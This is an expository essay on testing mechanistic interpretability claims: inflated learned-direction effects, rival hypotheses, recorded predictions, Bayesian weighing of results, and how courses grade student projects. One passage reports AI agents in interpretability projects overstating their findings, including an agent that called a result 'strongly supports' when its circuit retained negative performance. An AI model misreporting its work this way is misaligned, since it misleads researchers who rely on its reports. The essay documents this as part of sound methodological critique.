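When every pair of prompts shares one readout direction, patching a single direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole activation, where θ is the angle between the change in the activation and the readout direction. At 45°, this maximum is the 1.207 above. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a maximum of about 3.3.

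### How the training objective creates the excess

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which falls as the intended answer becomes more probable. The loss therefore keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch's effect matches that of copying the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS in fourteen models by patching the last activation before the output. The prompt affects the output only through that activation, so copying all of it has the same effect as replacing the prompt. When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, its median effect was 1.64–3.00 times as large as that, depending on the model. They then trained DAS from the same starting directions to minimise the squared difference between its effect and that of replacing the prompt. The median effect was then within 3% of the target. The excess under cross-entropy remained on new examples, so it isn't just overfitting.

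In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training with squared error still produced too large an effect when the target was the full effect of replacing the prompt, because most sites carry only part of that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. This shows that the excess depends on the objective, but if a direction was trained to match the whole-state effect, the match isn't evidence that the direction is right.

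Holding every later attention pattern at its unpatched values removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching. Many learned directions therefore work partly by making later attention heads attend more to the patched site. This may help explain why Liu and Chen found so few suspicious successes for DAS in unmodified models, since clamping MLP neurons can miss effects that pass through attention. A direction can also have an inflated effect without pushing any neuron outside its range.

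### The three-step reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Some sites matter only in combination, so also measure what the site adds when patched together with another part of the sentence in the same layer. Use the setting with the larger effect on the training pairs.
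2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the learned direction has an effect but whole-state patching has none, do not treat the result as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise holding attention fixed to measure how much of the learned effect passes through it. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B processes a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The effects below are fractions of the effect of replacing the whole prompt.

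| Site | Whole state | DAS | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | Large excess, mostly through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | No evidence that the network uses the site |

The check would have flagged Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction, since patching the whole layer did not weaken the right answer. But the check measures only the size of an effect, not its mechanism, so it would pass the misleading direction in their toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. It would also flag their residual-stream direction as inflated, because that direction has 1.14 times the effect of the whole activation, even though several other results support the direction.

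### Interactions with the rest of the network

Whole-state patching also has a weakness, because a component's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the network. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when a head and the rest of the network both run on the Colosseum prompt, 1 when only one of them does, and 0 when neither does. Breaking the head lowers the logit difference by 3, but restoring it raises the difference by only 1, and the gap of 2 is due to an interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

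*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that this interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly. The paper also compared how the two measures rank GPT-2 small's heads on the name-completion task. The rankings correlated at 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names, and at 0.51 when it used unrelated names. Closely matched prompts therefore make the baseline easier to interpret.

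Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether one head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. Patching heads one at a time can't test this, because changing the earlier head also changes the later one. They added two runs with the earlier head changed, one holding the later head at its original output and one replacing that output. On a connection from an S-inhibition head to a name mover in GPT-2 small, the name mover's effect changed by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. This supports treating the two heads' effects as separate on that connection, but it provides little evidence about others.

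### A procedure for a small model

A student can run these checks on GPT-2 small, where one of Liu and Chen's experiments took 2–8 minutes on a consumer graphics card or a laptop. The gender task is a good choice because DAS easily gives misleading results on it.

1. Make pairs such as "The king from Paris said that" and "The queen from Paris said that", keeping those the model answers correctly. Train a DAS direction in the residual stream at the noun, then test it on nouns that were not in the training pairs. This catches directions that work only for particular words. It misses a dormant pathway that works equally well for new words.
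2. Patch the whole activation at the same site, and compare its effect with that of the learned direction. This catches inflated effects and sites that have no effect of their own. It misses misleading directions whose effect is no larger than the whole, and can wrongly cast doubt on a faithful direction.
3. Retrain the direction with squared error, using the whole-state effect as the target. A large drop in the effect catches a result that depended on the objective. An effect of the right size can still come from the wrong mechanism.
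4. Record the natural range of each later MLP neuron on separate prompts with the same answer, then repeat the patch with the neurons clamped. This catches successes that need neurons outside their natural range. It misses unusual combinations and can miss routes through attention, and backup components can distort the result.
5. Repeat the patch with later attention patterns held at their unpatched values. This catches effects that depend on redirecting attention, but it can't show whether the network uses the same route naturally.
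6. Plant a visible pathway and an in-range one, then repeat steps 2 and 4 on patches that succeed through them. This catches a check that is broken or too weak for this model. It can't show how the check would do on natural pathways that work differently.
7. If the explanation combines two heads, measure the later head's effect with the earlier head unchanged and again with it changed. This catches an effect that doesn't carry over from one setting to the other. It misses interactions that appear only when three or more components change together.

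## Predicting an intervention's result before running it

The checks in the last section help researchers judge a patch that has already succeeded. By then they know the result and can easily believe that their explanation implied it all along. Writing down a prediction before running the intervention guards against this, as long as the prediction is specific enough to be wrong.

### What to write down

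A useful prediction has five parts:

- the intervention, meaning which activations to replace, at which positions and with what
- the quantity to measure, such as the average logit difference over a particular set of prompts
- the direction and rough size of the change
- the result that would refute the claim
- what each rival explanation predicts for the same intervention

It is easy to leave out what a rival hypothesis predicts. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), language models plan causal tests of their own hypotheses by filling in a form. The form has fields for the goal, the procedure, the inputs and the result to expect if the hypothesis is correct, but none for what a rival would predict. A model could therefore complete it properly and still propose a test that every rival would pass.

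Two papers on other aspects of language models give fuller examples. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, predicted that one quantity would be 0.435, give or take 0.03, and listed in a table what three rival hypotheses predicted for another experiment. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists fourteen predictions with the researchers' confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had split outcomes. Recording confidence lets researchers check, over many predictions, whether those given 90% come true about 90% of the time.

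Sometimes an experiment goes wrong in a way that makes the prediction impossible to judge. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) counts such predictions separately, as neither passed nor failed. Researchers need to set the conditions for this category in advance, or they could use it to discard failed predictions.

### Position or identity

In the name-completion circuit, the S-inhibition heads make later heads avoid the repeated name. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads could be signalling the repeated name's position (second of the two names) or its identity (John).

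To find out, a researcher can copy the output of all four S-inhibition heads from a run on "When Paul and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This prompt has different names, and the repeated name comes first. If the heads signal position, the later heads should avoid Mary, the name that comes first in the original prompt, and the answer should flip to "John". If the heads signal identity, the later heads should avoid Paul, who isn't in the original prompt.

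Under the identity account, the preference for "Mary" should weaken, perhaps to almost nothing, because the patch removes what was suppressing "John". A clear preference for "John" would contradict the account.

The patch can therefore distinguish the two accounts. The position account predicts that the average of logit(Mary) − logit(John) will fall from about 3.6 to below −1, and a higher value would count against the account. The threshold is −1 instead of 0 because the identity account allows a value near 0, and noise could push that value slightly below 0.

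Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on many prompts, along with others that changed position and identity in different combinations. The table shows their results, using Mary and John as the example. The predictions assume that only one signal matters and that reversing it reverses the logit difference.

| Heads' output copied from | Position only | Identity only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
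| "Anna and Paul … Paul" | 3.55 | 0 | 2.45 |
| "Paul and Anna … Paul" | −3.55 | 0 | −1.96 |
| "John and Mary … John" | −3.55 | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | 3.55 | −3.55 | 1.77 |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | −3.55 | −3.55 | −3.16 |

The answer flipped to "John", so identity can't be the only signal. But position can't be either, because changing the names without changing their order lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Wang and colleagues summarised the results as

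logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity.

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the identity variable is 0 when the names are unrelated. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference.

All six results are 0.14 to 0.45 higher than this formula gives, so something else may be adding about 0.3 in favour of "Mary", regardless of what the S-inhibition heads signal. A researcher who had predicted only a flip would have had no reason to notice this difference.

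"Position" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the name's place in the whole prompt or its place relative to the second mention. To distinguish these meanings, Wang and colleagues copied the heads' output from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it, which is evidence against the first meaning.

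The team ran similar tests on the duplicate-token and induction heads, which feed the S-inhibition heads. Changing the position signal in the earlier heads' output caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore carry information about position and very little about identity, so the identity signal probably reaches the S-inhibition heads by another route.

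### How much a result should count

A result changes the odds between two accounts by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other. Both accounts predict that ablating the S-inhibition heads would weaken the preference for "Mary", so that result would barely change the odds.

If a flip has a probability of 0.9 under the position account and 0.1 under the identity account, seeing one multiplies the odds in favor of the position account by nine. Someone who thought the accounts equally likely should now be 90% confident in the position account, and someone who gave it a 20% chance should be 69% confident. If the answer doesn't flip, the odds are divided by nine, because that result has a probability of 0.1 under the position account and 0.9 under the identity account.

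Asking only whether the answer flips can still mislead. Suppose a team considers a third account, in which both signals matter but position matters more, and writes down these probabilities before copying from "Paul and Anna … Paul":

| Logit difference after the patch | Position only | Identity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −3 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| −3 to −1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Above −1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

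Any value below −1 counts as a flip, so the probability of a flip is still 0.9 under the position account and 0.1 under the identity account. But the measured value, −1.96, is in the middle row. It favours position over identity by only 2.5 to 1, and favours the combined account over position by 3.5 to 1. A team that recorded only the flip would have become more confident in the position account, even though the value favoured the combined one.

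Running the same patch on a hundred more prompts would not multiply the odds by nine each time. The 0.1 probability under the identity account includes the chance that the patch flips the answer for some unrelated reason, such as a dormant pathway, which could affect every prompt. A different intervention that also distinguishes the accounts would usually add more evidence.

The probabilities are judgements, and reasonable people will choose different ones. A team still needs to record them before the run, because once it knows the result, it can assign that result a probability of 0.9 under its favourite explanation.

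### Pass marks for a bracket-reading network

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set numerical thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The network reads sequences of three kinds of bracket, and its outputs include how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann gave each part of the network a role, such as counting depth, and set four tests for this explanation. McCann then applied the explanation to four more networks, which were trained from different random starting points but had the same input and output weights.

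| Test | Threshold | First network | Other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in behaviour (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002–0.00019 |
| Difference in weights (mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Predicted and measured patching effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Predicted and measured ablation effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

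On the first network, the difference in behaviour was 1.74 times the limit. McCann reported this as a near miss instead of raising the limit, and traced most of it to the network's gradual switching from one depth to the next, which spreads some probability between neighbouring answers. The miss was small compared with the result for a deliberately damaged copy of the network, which scored 977 times worse than the real one.

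The three passes mean little, as McCann acknowledges. The explanation consisted of the network's own weights with roles attached, so there was no difference in weights to find. For the other two tests, McCann first predicted each component's effect with attribution patching, a quick approximation based on gradients. Across five networks, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the path from the average activation to the actual one. That total is mathematically identical to the effect of mean ablation, so the new method fixed the predictions but made the tests impossible to fail on the first network.

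The other four networks could fail these tests, and they did. Three of them met the limit for behaviour, but predictions from the first network were poor guides to which components mattered in any of them. (The two correlation tests reduce to the same measurement here, so this is one failure and not two.)

These failures led McCann to hypothesize that separately trained networks hold the same information along different directions. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, on one network and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second network's activations worse than guessing their average. After McCann rotated those activations to line up with the first network's, the reconstruction was almost as good as on the first network. The same approach worked on nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, which is stronger evidence because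 McCann had formed the hypothesis from the small networks.

The low correlations suggest that the networks also distribute computation differently across their components. A rotation alone wouldn't explain the failed predictions, because removing the same head would have the same effect in two networks that differed only by a rotation. A different order of heads wouldn't explain them either, because McCann's comparison had already allowed for that.

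McCann's plan changed too. The paper describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation, but it also reports using a tenth of the planned test samples and replacing both the prediction method and the planned hand-written program. These changes may be sensible, but readers need to know about all of them to judge which tests still count as planned in advance.

### Classroom evidence

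Evidence on whether predicting helps students comes from other subjects. Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom demonstrations*, studied 133 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each week, some class sections watched a demonstration and heard an explanation, some also predicted the result before watching, some predicted it and discussed it with classmates, and some saw no demonstration. The sections rotated, so every student experienced each condition about equally often. At the end of the semester, 122 students took a test on the same seven physical situations.

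| Condition | Correct result | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | 0 minutes |
| Watch | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predict, then watch | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predict, watch and discuss | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who predicted a demonstration's outcome before watching it gave significantly better explanations than students who saw no demonstration. Only 26% of their predictions were right, so the benefit probably didn't depend on guessing correctly. Predicting took about two extra minutes of class time. Watching alone did not significantly improve explanations. However, the study didn't compare the conditions with each other, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the six-point gap in explanations between predicting and watching alone could easily be chance.

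*Effective In-Class Demonstrations*, a teaching guide from Northeastern University's CATLR, cites a 2013 study in which about 40% of students did not remember a demonstration's correct outcome the next day. It recommends that students write their predictions down or submit them electronically.

Preregistration is a more formal version of the same idea. Researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date, before they collect or examine the data. For *Evaluating the Pedagogical Effectiveness of Study Preregistration in the Undergraduate Dissertation*, Pownall, Pennington and colleagues (2023) surveyed 89 psychology students in the UK before and after their final-year projects, which 52 of them preregistered.

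The researchers found no significant effect on students' attitudes to statistics or on how acceptable they considered questionable research practices. Students who preregistered became more confident that they understood open science. Their ratings rose from 4.40 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.30 to 4.60 for the others. The difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect, was only 1.75, below the 6 the team had set as its standard for evidence.

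The study can't show that preregistration has no effect on attitudes either. The team had hoped for 200 students but got 89, enough to reliably detect only fairly large effects. The students also weren't randomly assigned, and those who preregistered had started with more opportunity and motivation to do so. Only 25 of the 52 said they had followed their plan entirely, and the other 27 said "somewhat".

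The physics result seems more useful for teaching interpretability, because predicting a patch's result takes about as long as predicting a physics demonstration's. Small networks with known mechanisms make good demonstrations. In the network that copies its input using the hidden values (x, 0, x), students could predict what happens when they patch only the first unit, only the second, or a direction that combines the two. But in Crouch and colleagues' study, the instructor knew the right explanation and told the students, which nobody can do for a newly proposed circuit. Neither study measured whether students got better at testing explanations against rivals. The dissertation study also suggests that someone should compare a student's plan with what the student actually did, because having the plan on file isn't enough.

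### Keeping exploration separate

Researchers may object that early work has to be exploratory, because they can't predict what an attention head will do before they have looked at it, and that a fixed plan could discourage them from following up surprises. Students in the dissertation study raised a similar concern about rigidity.

People can explore freely, but what they find should not count as a test. In *How I think about my research process*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes exploration as a stage for gaining information and places hypothesis testing in a later stage, which he calls understanding. Predictions matter mainly in that later stage.

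Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used this split to study how language models write a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a long calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers to study, the direction to remove and the thresholds for passing, then tested their predictions on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 held, and they reported the misses.

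One successful prediction was that removing the chosen direction would do almost nothing in Phi-4, although the decision seemed at least as easy to locate there as in the other models. In the new cases, the intervention flipped about 4% of Phi-4's wrongly written minus signs on each of two tasks. The highest rate in any model was 93%, for Llama-3.3-70B on one task, but this was 13 of only 14 errors.

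Their explanation for the difference between models is weaker. They suggest that layers which always push towards a minus sign are easier to override than layers which amplify whichever sign the model has already selected, and they propose testing this on new models. The explanation already fits poorly, because Llama is their clearest example of an amplifier and so should be harder to override.

Smaller projects can use the same approach. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) ran a pilot on 40 neurons and wrote out three possible outcomes before extending the study to 400. Mahale registered the grid of name-completion analyses before the main run. Researchers can still add experiments later if they label them. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), for example, describes controls added during revision as post hoc.

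For the name-completion task, Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and 100 names. A student could explore with ten templates and 70 names and keep the rest for a confirmatory run. Splitting by template and name is better than splitting the finished prompts at random, because it also tests whether the explanation depends on particular words. The confirmatory run still needs an intervention that can distinguish between the rival hypotheses. If the prediction fails, the student can look for the reason in the same data, but those prompts then count as exploratory, so testing a revised prediction requires new ones.

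A dated prediction file is weaker evidence here than in psychology, where collecting data can take weeks. A patch on GPT-2 small takes seconds, so a student could run it, write the "prediction" and run it again. *Natural Ungrokking* set aside three random seeds and states that the networks trained from them had never been evaluated, but readers have to trust that statement. In a course, the instructor can avoid this problem by keeping the names and templates for the confirmatory test private until students hand in their predictions.

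## What interpretability courses and mentors grade now

An instructor can grade how well each student tested an explanation by holding back prompts until students hand in their predictions. The published criteria for recent interpretability courses mostly reward other things, such as a clear write-up or a finished replication. Neel Nanda asks for rival explanations most explicitly, but he does so to choose researchers to supervise, not to grade a class.

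### A replication project

The *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, for a Stanford course that ran in spring 2026, bases 25% of the grade on participation and 75% on a final project. For the project, students choose a paper from the past five years, reproduce one key experiment, and explain it in a way other students can follow.

Stanford's *CS 221M Final Project Description* lists two grading criteria: whether the students replicated a key figure (completion) and whether a classmate could follow the code and explanation well enough to get the gist of the paper (readability). Its examples are online tutorials that walk through published papers, and any one of these tutorials would receive full credit.

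Students can add an independent research project, which the instructors grade on clarity rather than completeness. The criterion requires only that classmates can easily understand the goal and the result. A student therefore loses no marks for an unfinished project, but might also lose none for a wrong explanation, such as mistaking McDougall and colleagues' suppression head for a copying head.

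A replication can test an explanation against a rival hypothesis if the original experiment did. For example, a student could reproduce Makelov and colleagues' comparison between patching one direction and patching the whole MLP layer. But the researchers had already thought of the rival and worked out what it predicted, and the student would know the result in advance.

The schedule leaves little time for extra work. Groups choose a paper in week 5, bring code that recreates one figure to class in week 7, and present a poster in week 10. Each group has a mentor who does interpretability research, and classmates give feedback in week 7. Someone may well suggest a rival explanation, but the group gets no marks for following it up.

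### A course that aims at publication

Neural Mechanics, a more ambitious course also taught in spring 2026, puts PhD students from other fields in teams with machine learning students and a mentor from an interpretability lab (Northeastern University, 2026). Each team studies how language models represent a concept from outside computer science, such as legal precedent, and tries to write a paper good enough for a major conference.

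Northeastern University's *Week 0* defines success as rigorous investigation, "not necessarily positive results", and tells students that carefully validated negative results are publishable. This removes one reason to settle on an explanation too early, because a team whose explanation fails can still do well.

Teams pitch their ideas in the second week of term, and the class discusses each pitch using five criteria from clinical research. Northeastern University's *Finding a Good Research Question* lists them as feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. None of them covers what else might explain the expected result. Students also have to imagine each possible finding and ask what it would change for the field. This can expose an experiment that nobody would care about, but not one whose result would be the same under every rival hypothesis.

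After the pitch, teams hand in something almost every week. They run patching experiments in week 5, train a probe (a classifier that reads information from activations) in week 6, and analyse circuits and refine their hypotheses in week 8. In weeks 9 and 10 they triangulate, which means repeating the work at a larger scale or on more varied material. The final paper was due on 22 April.

In an exercise from *Week 8*, Northeastern University's class on circuits, students write down which layers, positions and attention patterns they expect a model to use to recognise a pun. They then run an automated search and compare its results with their hypothesis. Next, they copy the activations of the five highest-ranked heads from a pun into a sentence that isn't one, and finally they ablate those heads.

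The students' prediction could turn out to be wrong, but it is only about location. The five heads might respond to a word's double meaning or only to the way jokes are usually phrased, and copying them from a pun would carry over both. The project work due that week requires a claim about function, because each team must explain how and why the model computes the team's concept the way it does.

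### What the validation checklist catches

The most detailed advice on testing is in Northeastern University's *Week 10*. Students learn that the strongest validation is to predict what an intervention will do, run it, and revise the interpretation if the prediction fails. They also get a checklist. Among other things, they should:

- repeat the analysis on a network with random weights
- compare the chosen components with random ones
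- find at least three independent methods that agree
- test the findings on held-out data
- report cases where the interpretation breaks down

This is far more than most courses ask for, yet a team could do nearly all of it and still be wrong. Suppose the team studies landmarks that are all in capital cities and claims that one head carries the city. The team predicts that copying the head's activation from the Louvre prompt will change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", and it does. Ablating the head breaks the answer, and a probe on the head's output identifies the right city. A third method, which uses gradients to estimate each head's effect, also picks out this head. The random network and random heads show nothing similar, and the findings hold for new capitals.

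All of this would also happen if the head carried only the country. The three methods agree because they all rely on prompts in which the city and the country change together. The team would discover the problem only if its search for failures happened to include a city like Pisa. The checklist includes two rival explanations, word frequency and position, but a team has to think of any others itself.

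The same notes include a project assignment in which 10–20 people try to predict the model's behaviour, some with the team's explanation and some without. The course timetable lists other work for those weeks, so students may never have had to do the project. A study like this could show that an explanation is useful, but people might predict the behaviour just as well with a rival explanation.

Peer review may also come too late for a classmate's rival hypothesis to affect the experiments, because teams finalise their experiments in week 10 and exchange drafts in week 11. Weekly team updates offer earlier chances to suggest one. In week 12, teams give five-minute talks on why their paper is "cool" and show their best evidence, which may not come from the test that was most likely to prove them wrong.

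Northeastern University's *Week 11*, on writing the paper, tells students that strong validation is crucial because critics accuse the field of "just finding patterns". It also tells them to resist pressure to oversell their work or hide its drawbacks. Students are asked to explain why existing solutions are unsatisfactory and why theirs is better, but this advice doesn't cover other explanations of their results.

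### Marks for criticising other people's work

A second Northeastern University course from that term, *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), bases 40% of the grade on presentations, discussion and critiques, 50% on a research project and 10% on participation. When the class discusses a paper, one student summarises it, one describes its strengths, and one, called Reviewer 2, criticises it.

The February readings gave Reviewer 2 good material: Shi and colleagues' statistical tests of circuits, Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT, and Makelov and colleagues' work on a misleading direction. By the time students presented their project proposals in March, they had seen how a convincing result can mislead. However, the syllabus describes the project only as applying interpretability methods. Students can earn credit for finding a rival explanation of a published result, but the syllabus doesn't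 require them to find one for their own results.

UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) gives project guidelines for a graduate reading group. The organisers look for "a well-posed question, a thoughtful approach, and honest reflection". They suggest six kinds of project, including testing an interpretability claim, extending a method and developing a theory. They value partial success on a hard problem more than a complete answer to a trivial one, so an inconclusive test of a hard question may still be well received.

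In week 9, each group also submits a one-page proposal describing what success would look like. This is close to requiring a prediction, but a group could write "we find the heads responsible" without stating what result would show that it had the wrong heads or the wrong account of what they do.

### What a mentor looks for

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and supervises junior researchers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, he lists scepticism among the skills he looks for in applications, which applicants can show through "clear discussion of the limitations of your evidence and alternative hypotheses". He much prefers a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating but overconfident one.

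He judges this from a piece of research. Applicants to the programme that began in autumn 2025 spent about 12 hours on a problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned. Ideally, they would identify a hypothesis and gather evidence for and against it.

Even so, an applicant could succeed without testing a rival explanation. Discussing an alternative takes less work than running an experiment that could favour it. Nanda also considers people who are exceptional at only one of the skills he lists, such as creativity or a willingness to run experiments. He is happy for applicants to try many things and interpret the results afterwards, which fits his view that exploration comes before hypothesis testing. But 12 hours may not leave much time for the testing.

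Other mentors use different criteria. Lee Sharkey, whom MATS lists as Apollo Research's chief strategy officer, assesses candidates on scientific background, mathematics, engineering, knowledge of AI safety and conscientiousness. He counts signs of scientific thinking as part of scientific background, but he doesn't mention rival explanations.

| Course or mentor | What earns credit | Full marks without testing a rival? |
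|---|---|---|
| Stanford, replication | A reproduced figure and a readable explanation | Yes |
| Stanford, independent project | Clear presentation | Yes |
| Northeastern University, Neural Mechanics | Rigorous investigation, whatever the result | Possibly, depending on how instructors judge rigour |
| Northeastern University, Actionable Interpretability | Critiques of papers, participation and a project | The syllabus doesn't rule it out |
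| UC Berkeley | A good question, approach and reflection | Yes, though the guidelines mention no marks |
| Nanda, for MATS | Several skills, including scepticism | An applicant could be accepted, but would miss a way to show scepticism |

### The case for grading clarity and completion

Beginners need to learn the tools before they can test anything. A student who copies activations from the wrong position will get a meaningless result, even if the rival hypotheses are well chosen. Reproducing a figure gives practice in running a model, recording its activations and intervening on them. In a course with a five-week project, this practice may be enough.

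A replication also has a known result, so if a student's plot differs from the published one, the cause is probably a bug, and a mentor can help find it. But when a student patches a newly proposed circuit and gets a surprising result, the cause could be a bug, a backup head or a false explanation, and the instructor may not know which.

Marking has to be quick and consistent too. Two instructors will usually agree on whether a notebook reproduces a figure. But they have to understand a claim, think of plausible rivals and work out what each predicts before they can judge whether an experiment could have refuted it. That could take longer than reading the whole report, and the instructors might disagree. Thinking of alternative explanations is also hard to learn. Nanda counts it among the skills that develop slowly because feedback is poor, and he expects to provide some of it himself as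 a supervisor.

A clear report is also easier to test, because a reader who knows exactly which heads matter and what they compute can think of a rival explanation and test it with the student's code. Grading an independent project on its presentation protects students who try something risky, since they can get a good mark without a positive result.

These are good reasons for grading a first replication this way. They are weaker for an independent project, where the student makes a new claim that can't be checked against a published figure. Grading for clarity can even reward the wrong account. The simple account of induction heads fits in a few sentences, while Redwood Research's higher-scoring revision is much harder to explain to a classmate. A student who expects marks only for readability has little reason to go beyond the simple account.

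Limited time doesn't fully explain the gap, because instructors in other courses already assess how students design experiments. The University of Washington's *Final Project*, for a winter 2026 course, lists designing experiments to answer a research question as one of four skills the staff evaluate. In CSC2541, the University of Toronto (2025) required students reporting on empirical studies to specify their hypotheses, the variables they controlled and how they measured the results. Students also had to state their assumptions and limitations.

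Other grading criteria could discourage students from testing explanations. MIT's *Final Project Grading Rubric* (2024), for a general deep learning course, gives 20 points for novelty and suggests analysing a model's learned mechanisms as one way to earn them. A student might reasonably conclude that a surprising new explanation would score higher than a careful test of an existing one, although an experiment that distinguished between two published explanations could also be novel.

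Toronto's requirement comes closest to what a test of a circuit claim needs. In the landmark example, the team could meet it by stating that the head carries the city, using the same sentence form in every prompt, and measuring the logit difference. But the team wouldn't have to write down what to expect if the head carried the country instead, so it would still have no reason to include Pisa.

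## A marking scheme for tests of circuit claims

Few of the courses in the last section require students to test a rival explanation, so an instructor who wants to grade such tests needs new criteria. A good place to start is the checklist that Lan and colleagues wrote for auditing claims about small circuits. It asks for evidence on seven points:

- sufficiency: the circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network
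- necessity: the behaviour suffers when researchers ablate the circuit
- sparsity: the circuit is a small part of the network
- held-out data: the account works on inputs that played no part in forming it
- causal intervention: the researchers changed activations as well as observing them
- null baselines: the method finds nothing similar where there is nothing to find
- stability: the result doesn't depend on the random seed or on arbitrary choices during the search

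### What the checklist misses

Lan and colleagues also built a tool that asks a language model whether a written explanation contains clear evidence on each point. They tried the tool on a toy explanation of the name-completion circuit, using a ten-item version of the list. The explanation passed eight items and failed the two on stability, because it didn't mention repeating the work with other random seeds or trying different choices when two components tied for removal. Those choices can change the final circuit.

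The tool checks only the written account, which may not match the experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and data behind 30 interpretability projects, most of them by AI agents. One agent concluded that its result "strongly supports" the published account of name completion, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, ablating the supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

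The checklist also has no item for rival explanations, although Lan and colleagues recommend testing alternative hypotheses in a longer list of guidelines. A team that mistook a country for a city could therefore pass it, as they could Northeastern University's checklist. An accurate account could also fail some points. For example, it would fail on sparsity if the behaviour depends on much of the network. Lan and colleagues intend their guidelines as "guides, not doctrines" and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

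### Seven criteria worth 20 points

The scheme below is a new proposal. Like the checklist, it covers interventions and baselines, but it drops the requirement that the circuit be small. It gives 8 of the 20 points to the rival hypothesis and the experiment that tests it. The number in each cell is the mark, and missing work earns 0.

| Criterion | Weak | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that can fail | 0: says a head "is involved" | 1: says what the head does | 2: also says on which inputs, and what would refute the claim |
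| A serious rival | 1: conflicts with results already seen | 2: fits those results but makes vague predictions | 3: fits them, makes definite predictions and is plausible |
| A discriminating intervention | 1: both accounts predict the same result | 3: the predictions differ, but something else could explain the result | 5: the predictions differ, and a control rules out the likeliest other cause |
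| A prediction recorded beforehand | 1: says only that the output will change | 2: gives a direction under each account | 3: also gives sizes and a refuting result |
| Suitable baselines | 1: compares only with the intact network | 2: adds random components of the same kind | 3: also repeats the test on new data or another network |
| Failed predictions reported | 0: omits some | 1: lists every prediction and its result | 2: also says how each result affects the claim |
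| A conclusion no stronger than the evidence | 0: treats the account as proved | 1: limits the claim but ignores remaining rivals | 2: says what the tests support and which rivals remain |

The intervention gets the most points because good work on the other criteria can't replace it. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about a neuron in their translation model that might respond to doctors or to men. Both readings are reproducible, so only inputs on which their predictions differ can show which one justifies changing the model.

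Suitable baselines depend on the method: whole-state patching for a learned direction, for example, and random circuits of the same size for a circuit.

Students can prepare for the last two criteria by writing a conclusion for each possible result before running the test. Mahale drafted two abstracts for *Explanation Multiplicity* before the main run, so that neither outcome could be written up as a surprise. The published paper includes a rejected hypothesis in its table of outcomes and lists conclusions that the results do not support. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) also has a conclusion written in advance for every outcome, including failure. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and the failures determined what the next stage tested.

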